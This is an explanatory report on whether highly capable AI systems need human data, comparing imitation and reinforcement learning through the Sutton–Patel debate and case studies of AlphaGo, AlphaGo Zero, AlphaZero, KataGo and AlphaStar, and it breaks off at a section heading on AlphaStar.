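# Do highly capable AI systems need to learn from human data?

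## The question, the terms and the three answers

A machine-learning system that acts, whether it plays Go, drives a car or answers questions, can learn its behavior in two ways. Developers can train it to reproduce what people did in similar situations, which is called imitation learning, or let it try actions and adjust it according to the results, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). They train today's large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in both ways, first on human text and later on tasks with scored outcomes. In this report, "human data" means records of human behavior used in training, chiefly text and recorded examples of people doing a task. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs such data to reach and surpass human ability.

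Richard Sutton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated this question in autumn 2025. Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay on why methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that scale with computation. In the September interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him why a system could not start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle makes such a start bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". Patel responded on 4 October in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that human data is not necessarily harmful, but that "at enough scale it just isn't significantly helpful".

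Sutton argues that human data is harmful because systems that rely on it end up behind systems that learn from their own experience. He has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Patel considers human data non-essential, a convenience whose effect fades as later training grows. Others hold that it is necessary, because without it a system facing a hard task would never get far enough to learn anything. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, took roughly this view in Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, saying of agents that operate a computer, "You have to get the language model first".

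The answers overlap, despite their labels. Patel also thinks that nobody could have trained today's models from scratch (from random network weights, with no human data) to win olympiad medals or write whole applications. His view is close to "necessary" for the present and "non-essential" for the long run.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Both kinds of training adjust a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. In a neural network, this probability depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training changes.

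Imitation learning begins with demonstrations: game records, driving logs, worked solutions. Its simplest and commonest form, behavior cloning, turns every recorded moment into a prediction exercise. The objective is to

maximize the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Because of the logarithm, the penalty rises steeply when the policy gives the demonstrated action a very low probability. A probability of 0.9 produces a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 produces a loss of 4.6. The method is attractive because people can often demonstrate what they cannot specify, and the survey gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

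This objective does not include a measure of success. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe a learner that never observes a reward and tries to come close to the expert's performance, where the expert may be any policy, good or bad. An old worry about such learners is that small errors accumulate, because one odd move leads to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the next move is likely to be worse. Foster and colleagues prove that this need not make long tasks harder. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator is a network that can represent the expert's policy and uses one set of weights for all steps, then the imitator's shortfall is at most proportional to R · log|Π| / n, where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The length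 of the task does not appear in this bound. More demonstrations bring the imitator closer to the expert's performance, but the result does not provide a way to exceed it.

The expert in imitation learning need not be a person. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the field as the imitation of "proficient agents", and a network can imitate a stronger program. Imitation and the use of human data are therefore distinct, though they usually occur together.

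Reinforcement learning replaces the record with a score. Sutton and Barto, in their standard textbook, define it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward, with a learner that must discover by trying which actions pay. The objective is to

maximize E[r], the expected reward when the policy itself chooses the actions.

The expectation matters because the training data now come from the policy's own behavior. As the policy changes, so do the situations it encounters and learns from. The formula has no term for a demonstrator's skill, but if the policy never receives a reward, training has no behavior to reinforce.

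Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponents, partners or tasks come from the system itself. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define it as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The opponents therefore improve as the learner does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as a natural curriculum, but notes that the learner can forget how to beat earlier versions of itself and end up repeating the same cycle of strategies. One remedy is to train it against a mixture of all its earlier versions, though many of those opponents are too weak to teach it much.

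### How a language model combines them

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text written mostly by people. This is imitation learning, where the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. The resulting network is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, shows how much a base model differs from an assistant. Given a quiz question, a base model may produce another one instead of an answer, because that is what usually comes next in a quiz.

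Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train the model by imitation, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples that pair an instruction with a good response. People write some of these examples and other models write the rest. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which people compare two of the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program that checks the model's result, for instance whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on efficient ways to do this training, defines the aim as maximizing the expected reward r(x, y), where the problem x is drawn from a fixed set and the answer y from the model. This training almost always has a warm start, meaning that RL begins from a network already trained by imitation.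 Some researchers skip SFT and apply RL directly to a base model, which is called "zero" RL, but the base model has still been trained on human text.

### What people supply

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe current AI as built on human-generated data, expert examples and human preferences. It helps to distinguish these three inputs and add a fourth.

Demonstrations show how someone did the task. Text includes some demonstrations, such as worked proofs, along with much description, argument and chatter. Preference judgments carry less information because they only rank outputs the system has already produced. The rules, rewards and environments that people design define success without showing how to achieve it.

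"No human data" is a much narrower claim than "no human input", because a system can learn without human demonstrations or text and still depend heavily on human design. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists what its makers gave it: the exact rules, a scoring method suited to computers, a network shaped to the grid of the board, and the fact that rotated or mirrored positions are equivalent. In the Dwarkesh Podcast response, Patel makes a similar point about language models, whose RL environments he calls "human furnished playgrounds".

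Some inputs are borderline cases of human data. A mathematics problem with a known answer is human text, but if the model is given only the problem, and a program uses the answer only to check the model's result, the problem and answer function as part of the environment. Example solutions written by another model contain no human-written sentences but may still pass on what that model learned from human text. A claim that a system used no human data must also rule out this indirect use.

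### Why imitation might be needed

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with 50 options and only one right choice, and the only reward comes at the end if every choice was right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/50)^20, or about once in 10^34 tries. At a billion tries a second, the first success would take about 3 × 10^17 years. Until then, every attempt gets zero reward, so the rewards give RL no basis for favoring one action over another.

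If imitation brings the policy to 80% accuracy per step, it completes the task with probability 0.8^20, or about once in 87 tries. A policy that fails almost 99% of the time would be nearly useless as a finished product, but it succeeds often enough for reinforcement to improve it. If reinforcing the successful runs raises the accuracy to 90%, the policy succeeds about once in 8 tries, and at 95% about once in 3. Even a crude imitator that is right half the time at each step would succeed about once in a million tries, and a fast simulator can run that many.

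| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 2% (random choice among 50) | about 1 in 10^34 |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80% | about 1 in 87 |
| 90% | about 1 in 8 |
| 95% | about 1 in 3 |

Real tasks are easier than this at the start, because many routes usually lead to success, but the exponential growth still occurs. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, worked on an Atari game in which the player must climb down a ladder and a rope, jump over a skull and climb again before collecting the first key. Random play earned a reward about once in half a million steps. Karpathy had the same problem at OpenAI when he tried to train agents to use web pages by keyboard and mouse. Random clicking produced rewards too rarely for the agents to learn.

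Language models have the same problem. In a popular RL method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, the differences are all zero and the weights do not change. With groups of 16, the 80% policy above would have at least one success in roughly one group out of six, and the random policy would practically never have one.

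Demonstrations are a natural solution. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), they helped a robot learner get past the random phase on a block-stacking task and reach nonzero rewards early. Demonstrations can also help an agent that isn't trained to copy them. Salimans and Chen recorded a single playthrough of a game, placed their agent just before the end of the recording, let RL learn the last stretch, and then moved the starting point back little by little. They never trained the agent to imitate the recording. In the 20-step example, each newly added step would take about 50 tries to find, so the whole task would take around a thousand tries instead of 10^34. Their agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration, partly by using a feature of the game that the two researchers hadn't known about.

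Other solutions need no human data. A designer can reward the learner for partial progress, which splits the long chain of actions before a reward into shorter ones. Self-play in a game with a winner and a loser removes the problem almost entirely, because one player wins even when both play at random. The case that human data is necessary is therefore strongest where the reward comes late, nobody knows how to grade partial progress, and no evenly matched opponent can take the place of a grader.

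### Start, speed and final level

Human data could change whether learning starts at all, how fast it goes, or where it ends. *Transfer Learning* (Torrey and Shavlik, 2009), a survey of how knowledge from one task helps with another, uses a similar division. It compares learners with and without prior knowledge on their performance before any further training, the time they need to learn the task fully, and their final performance. Failure to start is the extreme case, in which the learner without prior knowledge stays at zero and so has no learning speed to compare.

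These effects can point in opposite directions. An imitator that rarely tries actions people never take will reach ordinary rewards quickly, but it will also seldom discover an unfamiliar action that earns a higher reward. Its performance may start higher and level off lower. Torrey and Shavlik call it negative transfer when prior knowledge reduces performance, and Silver and colleagues raised the possibility that expert data limits the performance of systems trained to copy it.

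Much of the disagreement over human data arises because people are talking about different stages of training. "Necessary" is a claim about the start, and "harmful" is mostly a claim about the end. "Non-essential" means that human data gives an early advantage that does not last. The data has then "washed out", meaning that final performance no longer depends on whether training began with it. Evidence of a faster start cannot show whether human data is harmful or non-essential, because we would expect a faster start in either case.

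### The ideal test

The cleanest experiment would train the same system with and without human data, keeping the task, network, RL method, reward, environment and amount of computation fixed. Both runs would continue until performance levelled off, because stopping early would measure how fast the system learns and might reveal little about its final performance. Each run would need to be repeated with several different random seeds.

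In games, the natural measure of skill is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. For language models, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A large k measures which problems the model can solve at all, while k = 1 measures how reliably it solves them.

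Few experiments come near this standard. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Salimans and Chen needed 128 graphics processors for two weeks to train one agent, and did not have the resources to check whether a second run would turn out the same. Another is that teams who stop using human data tend to improve the network and the algorithm at the same time, so the gain has several possible causes. Imitation also uses computation, which a fair comparison should include in the total for the warm-started run. For a language model, that means including all of pretraining. And when the run without human data never scores above zero, the experimenter learns only that this method failed with this amount of computation. A better method of exploration, or a thousand times the computation, might still have worked.

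## Go: the same game learned with and without human games

Go comes closer than most subjects to the ideal test. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of Go programs. The early ones began by imitating human players, but the last, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

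### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play, then search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the first version of AlphaGo learned in stages. In the first stage, behavior cloning, a policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. After three weeks of training on 50 GPUs, it picked the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier network from another group.

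The team then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

AlphaGo also needed a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. When the team trained one on the human games, it memorized them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. All the positions in a game share one result, so the 160,000 human games provided only 160,000 results to learn from. The team instead had the self-play network generate about 30 million games and took one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to about 0.23. The first AlphaGo therefore had too few human games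 to train one of its two main networks well.

During play, Monte Carlo tree search joined the parts together. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by running thousands of simulations from the current position. At each step down the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, N is the number of simulations that have included it, and P is the probability the policy network gives it. The search therefore starts with moves the policy network rates as probable and shifts toward moves with good average results. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast playout to the end of the game. The rule for choosing rollout moves was also trained on human games. When time ran out,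 AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

At this stage, human data still improved the finished program. AlphaGo played better when P came from the network that imitated people than when it came from the self-play network, although the self-play network was much stronger on its own. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training had concentrated on a single best move.

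AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A larger version, known as AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero: one loop

AlphaGo Zero replaced the stages with one network and one loop. The network takes the board and its recent history and gives two outputs: p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the winner. It begins with random weights, and training then repeats four steps:

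1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 search simulations, which produce π, a new set of move probabilities based on how often the search visited each move.
2. At the end of each game the rules determine the winner, z, recorded as +1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The new network replaces the old one if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games.

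The quantity that training minimizes is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term has the same form as the behavior-cloning objective in the previous section, with the program's own search in place of the human expert. In this sense AlphaGo Zero still learns by imitation, but the search it imitates improves as the network does.

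The search plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but simulations through that move keep ending well. The move's Q rises, the search runs more simulations through it, and it may end up with 60% of the visits. Training then moves the network's probability for that move from 5% toward 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

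Every game of Go has a winner, so self-play training can start from random play. Positions near the end are the easiest to connect with a result. Once the network can evaluate those accurately, searches from slightly earlier positions can reach them and use the evaluations, so the network can learn to evaluate progressively earlier positions.

Many researchers had expected such a system to be unstable without a human start. The first AlphaGo had used its pool of earlier opponents to guard against forgetting and cycling, but Zero did without one. In an online question-and-answer session in 2017, David Silver credited the search, saying that training on moves improved by search seemed much steadier than adjusting a policy based on wins and losses. Thomas Anthony, who had developed a nearly identical algorithm called Expert Iteration, explained further in the same session. In ordinary self-play,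 a network can learn to steer toward positions its opponent handles badly, even if the approach is unsound. With search, the opponent is likely to find the right reply during the game, so the trick fails before the network learns it. Anthony's group had removed several other features suspected of keeping training stable, including the large store of past games, and training still went smoothly.

### The scores

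Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the match conditions used in Seoul. It played on 4 TPUs, Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament played at five seconds a move.

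| Program | Began from human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |
| The same Zero network, without search | No | 3,055 |

The 100–0 score is the most famous result but one of the least informative about human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older kind of network and kept its policy and value networks separate. To measure the effect of these design differences without any contribution from human games, the team trained four designs on the same set of self-play games and used each with the same search. Switching to the newer residual design, borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly another 600.

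The table supports the same conclusion. Zero leads AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points, but AlphaGo Master, which began from human games as Lee did, already leads Lee by 1,119. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the result, that the program was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. They also attributed its much greater power to the change of algorithm, and Master used the same algorithm.

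### The same network trained on human games

The team also trained a network with the same design as Zero's to predict human moves from the KGS games. This network then played with search, as Zero did, so design can't explain the difference between them.

The human-trained network predicted human moves better than Zero did. On professional games that neither network had trained on, it matched the player's choice 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for Zero after three days of training. But Zero played better, overtaking the human-trained network within the first 24 hours. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) estimates from the published curves that this happened at about 20 hours, and that the human-trained network levelled off near 3,500 Elo after about 40 hours.

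A third measure is how well each network predicted who won those professional games, and the paper is inconsistent about it. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network did better, but their table shows it with a higher error, 0.207 against 0.177 for Zero. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, the paper's curves also show Zero ahead after about 15 hours. If the table is right, Zero judged positions from human games better than the network trained on them, despite never having seen a human game and being worse at predicting the players' next moves.

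The comparison is strong evidence against stopping at imitation, but much weaker evidence about starting there, because the human-trained network never went on to learn by self-play. That network also had few game results to learn from. The KGS set from 2016 held 160,000 games, and to prevent memorization the team cut the weight on game results to a hundredth of the weight on moves. Even so, its 3,500 Elo is well above Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 at the time of the first AlphaGo paper, so a network that only copied strong amateurs seems to have played better than a professional once search was added.

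### AlphaGo Master

Comparing AlphaGo Master with AlphaGo Zero is the closest thing to a controlled test of starting from human data. According to Silver and colleagues, the two used the same network architecture, RL algorithm and tree search, and both played on 4 TPUs. But Master's training started from a network that had learned human moves, then continued by self-play. This is the most important comparison in Go for assessing Sutton's claim that such starts turn out badly.

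Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. This is close to the 87% win rate that the 327-point gap in their ratings predicts.

Master differed in two other ways, however. It received AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted input features as well as the plain positions of the stones. In the first AlphaGo, these features included how many free points each group of stones had left and whether a move would win a ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. Master also kept the rollouts. If the rollout moves still came from the rule used in the first AlphaGo, human games influenced Master during play as well as at the start of training.

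The features probably helped Master. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu tested similar ones in KataGo, a later open-source program that learns Go by self-play. When he removed the Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing, the program was 161 Elo points weaker after about two days of training. If Master gained a similar advantage, the human start and the rollouts together must have weakened it by more than 327 points. But two days is early in training, and a network that trains for weeks may learn the same facts without being given those inputs. Zero did eventually learn ladders, though surprisingly late, given that human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

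The effect of the rollouts is harder to guess. In the first AlphaGo, combining them with the value network worked far better than using either alone. Zero's network evaluated positions much more accurately, so averaging in fast, crude rollouts may have made its evaluations worse.

Silver and colleagues also don't give the size of Master's network or the length of its training. The only clue to the length is a footnote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It gives the training time of both Master and Zero as 100 times a figure that appears to be eight hours, or about a month each. If so, the two had similar amounts of training, but a difference in network size could still account for part of the gap.

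So nobody can say how much of the 327 points is due to human data. It could be all, none, or even more than 327, if the features gave Master an advantage that the human start cancelled. Programs of this kind can also produce a lopsided score with no difference in human data, so such a score doesn't settle the question either. In a podcast interview covered by Chess.com in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver predicted that the same algorithm with more computation would beat its earlier self 100–0, and that this could happen repeatedly.

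### Held back, or no longer helped?

Human games could plausibly have held Master back by narrowing its search. In the search formula, the bonus for trying a move is proportional to P, the probability the network gives that move. If a network trained on human games gives an unfamiliar move a probability of 0.1%, that move gets a hundredth of the bonus of a move at 10%, and the search may never explore it enough to find that it is good. Training then teaches the network to copy a search that ignored the move, so the network keeps the human bias against it.

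The algorithm has a defense against this, though. In self-play, random noise makes up a quarter of the probabilities at the position where each search begins, so the search has some chance of examining any legal move properly. Zero's history also shows that self-play can break habits. Zero rediscovered five corner sequences common in human play. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation. Self-play could presumably have replaced the same sequence in a network that had learned it from people.

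Zero also ended up choosing many of the same moves as human professionals. Its 40-day network matched their moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the weaker three-day network, although the 40-day network was also larger.

Master's record supports the view that human games merely stopped mattering. Master started from human games and beat the world's strongest professionals 60–0, so that start did not confine it to human level. If the human games imposed any limit, it was far above the level of the people who played them. A Go program can become superhuman with or without human games.

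Zero finished 327 points ahead, so the fact that both programs are superhuman doesn't show that the effect of the human data washed out. The rollouts, the features or the size of the network could explain the gap, but so far no one has shown that they do. No one has ruled them out either, which would be necessary to show that the human data did harm.

The Go results show that human games are not necessary. They also make a large lasting benefit from human games unlikely, since Master had both human games and handcrafted features and still lost to Zero. The 2016 finding that the imitating network worked better in search is consistent with this. Human players supplied a useful variety of candidate moves, which self-play training did not yet do. Zero's network later gained its own source of variety by learning to predict the full spread of moves that the search had explored.

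The team could have run a cleaner test with the network from the comparison above, which had Zero's exact design and was trained on human moves. They could have started self-play from that network, with no handcrafted features or rollouts, and let it run as long as Zero. They report no such run. When someone asked in the 2017 session whether Zero was still training, Silver replied that AlphaGo was retired and that its people and hardware had moved to other projects.

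### What people still supplied

The rules of Go, one of the human inputs listed in the previous section, are short, but they gave Zero a perfect simulator. For any position and any move, the program could determine exactly what follows with very little computation and without making the move in a real game. At 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the three-day run involved on the order of a trillion simulated steps. Zero also had access to the entire state of the game and always received a clear result at the end. The scoring method was chosen because it gives a definite result even for the unfinished-looking boards that poor players leave.

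People also tuned the system. They took the network design from image recognition and set the search parameters with an automatic procedure, based on a network from a preliminary run. But they left out advice that all earlier programs had included, never to fill in one's own "eyes" (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive), so Zero had to learn this by losing games.

Silver and colleagues used a successor, AlphaZero, to test whether the method depended on anything specific to Go. They removed the use of symmetry, which chess lacks, and trained separate networks from random weights for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with nearly identical settings.

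| Game | Training | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on decades of human engineering. Critics objected to the conditions of the chess match, but the writer gwern noted that the 2018 journal version used longer training and fairer terms, and the overall result was the same. AlphaZero also found the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself and played each of them often during training.

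These results add two more games to the evidence that human data isn't necessary. They add little evidence on whether it does harm, because Stockfish differed from AlphaZero in almost every respect and DeepMind reported no version of AlphaZero that started from human chess games. A later section discusses language models that researchers have since trained on such games. All three games also share the conditions that made AlphaGo Zero possible: exact rules, no hidden information and a result at the end.

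### The cost of starting from scratch

Starting from human games would have saved DeepMind very little time. AlphaGo Zero needed about 20 hours of self-play to catch the network trained to imitate human players, which itself took about 40 hours of training to level off. Human games could save a lot of computation, though, because most of the computation in self-play goes into generating games, and people had already played the KGS games. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games and only 64 newer ones to train the network.

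Few others could afford as much computing power as AlphaZero used. Wu estimates that its main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, and that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo passed ELF's final strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF used. Like AlphaZero, KataGo began from random play and used no human games.

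Wu measured the contribution of several changes by removing them one at a time. The largest gain came from giving the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero's value estimate learns only from who won, which is one noisy bit for a whole game. KataGo also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board, so after a loss the training signal shows where on the board its judgment was wrong. Without these extra targets, training to the same strength took about 1.65 times as long. Another gain came from searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, which produced more finished games for the same computation. Removing the Go-specific features and passing rules made training take 1.55 times as long. Part of the improvement therefore came from human knowledge of Go, supplied as features and targets instead of as games.

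Stronger play still takes more computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on programs trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, estimates that training a later version of KataGo took at least 15,900 GPU-days. But the computing needed to train a strong player from scratch had fallen a lot. Wu reports that people using KataGo's code had reached strong or even top amateur level on a single GPU within days.

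Other researchers have worked on the early phase of training, when learning is slow and human games would help most. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020), Wang, Preuss and Plaat strengthened the search early in training by adding rollouts and other classic search techniques, some of which they combined with the network's own estimates. Most of these additions produced stronger players in three small board games, again without human data. It is less certain how well such efficiency gains carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model, but cautions that a division of computing effort that suits long games of Go may not suit chess.

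## StarCraft II and Dota 2: human replays kept, and done without

AlphaGo Zero could see the whole Go board, the rules were simple, and simulating future moves took little computation. These advantages are much weaker in StarCraft II and Dota 2, two video games with large professional scenes. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II using human replays throughout its training. The same year, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions without imitating human games.

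### Why StarCraft II is hard to learn from scratch

StarCraft II players gather resources, construct buildings and command up to hundreds of units in real time, and a player who loses every building loses the match. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes several features that make the game hard to learn. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout or guess what the opponent is preparing. An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. This gives about 10^26 possibilities at each step, compared with about 250 in Go. The result comes only after thousands of actions.

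Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from air units, it must construct the right buildings in the right order, build the aircraft and use them well. An agent that does only part of this wastes resources and loses more often, so training makes it less likely to try again. Random variation will almost never produce the whole sequence.

Self-play also helps less at the start than in Go, where even random play produces a winner. In StarCraft II, two random players would probably rarely destroy all of each other's buildings, and AlphaStar's reward for a draw was zero.

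Strategies also beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Search had helped AlphaGo Zero avoid such cycles, but AlphaStar did not search ahead, partly because hidden information makes it hard to predict what follows a move. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, reported that standard RL agents couldn't beat even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

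### How AlphaStar used human replays

AlphaStar began with behavior cloning on 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%. The team then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 on the game's official scale. The resulting agent averaged a rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, the official game server, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Imitation alone produced a good player, but one rated about 2,500 points below the minimum for the players it had copied last.

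This agent's weights gave RL a warm start. Vinyals and colleagues used the human data in two further ways during RL.

One was a penalty for drifting away from the imitating policy. In simplified form, the objective becomes

maximize E[r] − β · D, where D = Σ π_h(a | s) log [π_h(a | s) / π(a | s)].

Here π_h is a frozen copy of the imitating policy, π is the policy in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the imitator chooses to build aircraft 5% of the time. If RL halves this to 2.5%, the choice adds about 0.03 to D, but if RL cuts it to 0.01%, the choice adds about 0.31. The penalty therefore lets RL change how often the policy picks an option, but discourages it from dropping options that people use.

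The other was a statistic called z, which summarizes the strategy in one human game. It records the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared over the whole game. In many training games, AlphaStar received a z drawn from a replay and earned extra reward for following it. The reward depended partly on the edit distance between AlphaStar's build order and the human's, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. An agent with an aircraft-based z could therefore earn reward for building aircraft even in games it lost, which gave it enough practice to learn to use them. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time, and in some games the agent chose its own strategy. It also played without a z when the team tested it against people.

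### The league

To deal with the cycles, the team trained a league of 12 agents. It trained three main agents, one for each playable race, to beat every opponent in the league. It trained three "main exploiters" to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. It regularly saved frozen copies of all 12 agents as future opponents, almost 900 in total, and the main agents played most often against the copies that were hardest for them to beat.

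Human data also entered training through the exploiters. Each time the league saved a copy of a main exploiter, that exploiter went back to the policy trained to imitate humans. League exploiters did so a quarter of the time. As a result, human-like play kept reappearing among the opponents.

After 44 days, AlphaStar's ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275 depending on the race, above 99.8% of ranked players. These ratings reached Grandmaster, the highest league, but they don't show that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals. In DeepMind's 2019 announcement of the result, *AlphaStar*, the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

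### AlphaStar with less human data

Vinyals and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure their effect. They used a smaller setup with one map, one race and no exploiters. The table gives each variant's Elo against a fixed set of test agents. A bot that never acts has a rating of zero on this scale, so the numbers aren't comparable with the Go ratings.

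| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| **RL with no human data** | **149** |
| Built-in bot, "very easy" | 418 |
| Built-in bot, "elite" | 603 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL with a warm start | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the statistic z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent stayed below the easiest built-in bot. This is close to the failure to start described in the first section.

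More surprisingly, RL that began from the imitating policy and was free to change it gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380, so most of the benefit of human data during RL came from continuing to use it rather than from the warm start. DeepMind's explanation is that the imitating policy can already carry out many strategies, but some are easier to improve than others. Plain RL concentrates on the easier ones, and the rest come to look worse because the agent no longer practices them.

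The team added the parts in a single order, so these gains are not independent measurements, and the table doesn't show how much z would have helped without the penalty. The test agents also either came from the full league, which started from human replays, or had learned to follow particular human strategies. An agent with an entirely different background might do somewhat better against other opponents, but hardly well enough to change the conclusion about the variant at 149.

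### A small training budget

The ablation compares agents after 10^10 training steps. At the main run's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that takes a little over two days, about a twentieth of the main run's length. AlphaStar's steps were 0.37 seconds apart on average, so 10^10 steps amount to at most about 120 years of play, while OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of play a day for months.

Removing the human replays also removed the extra rewards for following z, which came from those replays. This left the agent with only a reward for winning or losing at the end of the game.

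The experiment therefore shows that human data helped enormously early in training under a sparse reward. It doesn't show how well a longer run without that data would have done, or whether rewards for partial progress would have helped. DeepMind made a stronger claim, writing that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a review of game-playing AI, also stresses that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when training started with human demonstrations. That is correct, but DeepMind reported no full-length run without them.

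### Whether the human data held AlphaStar back

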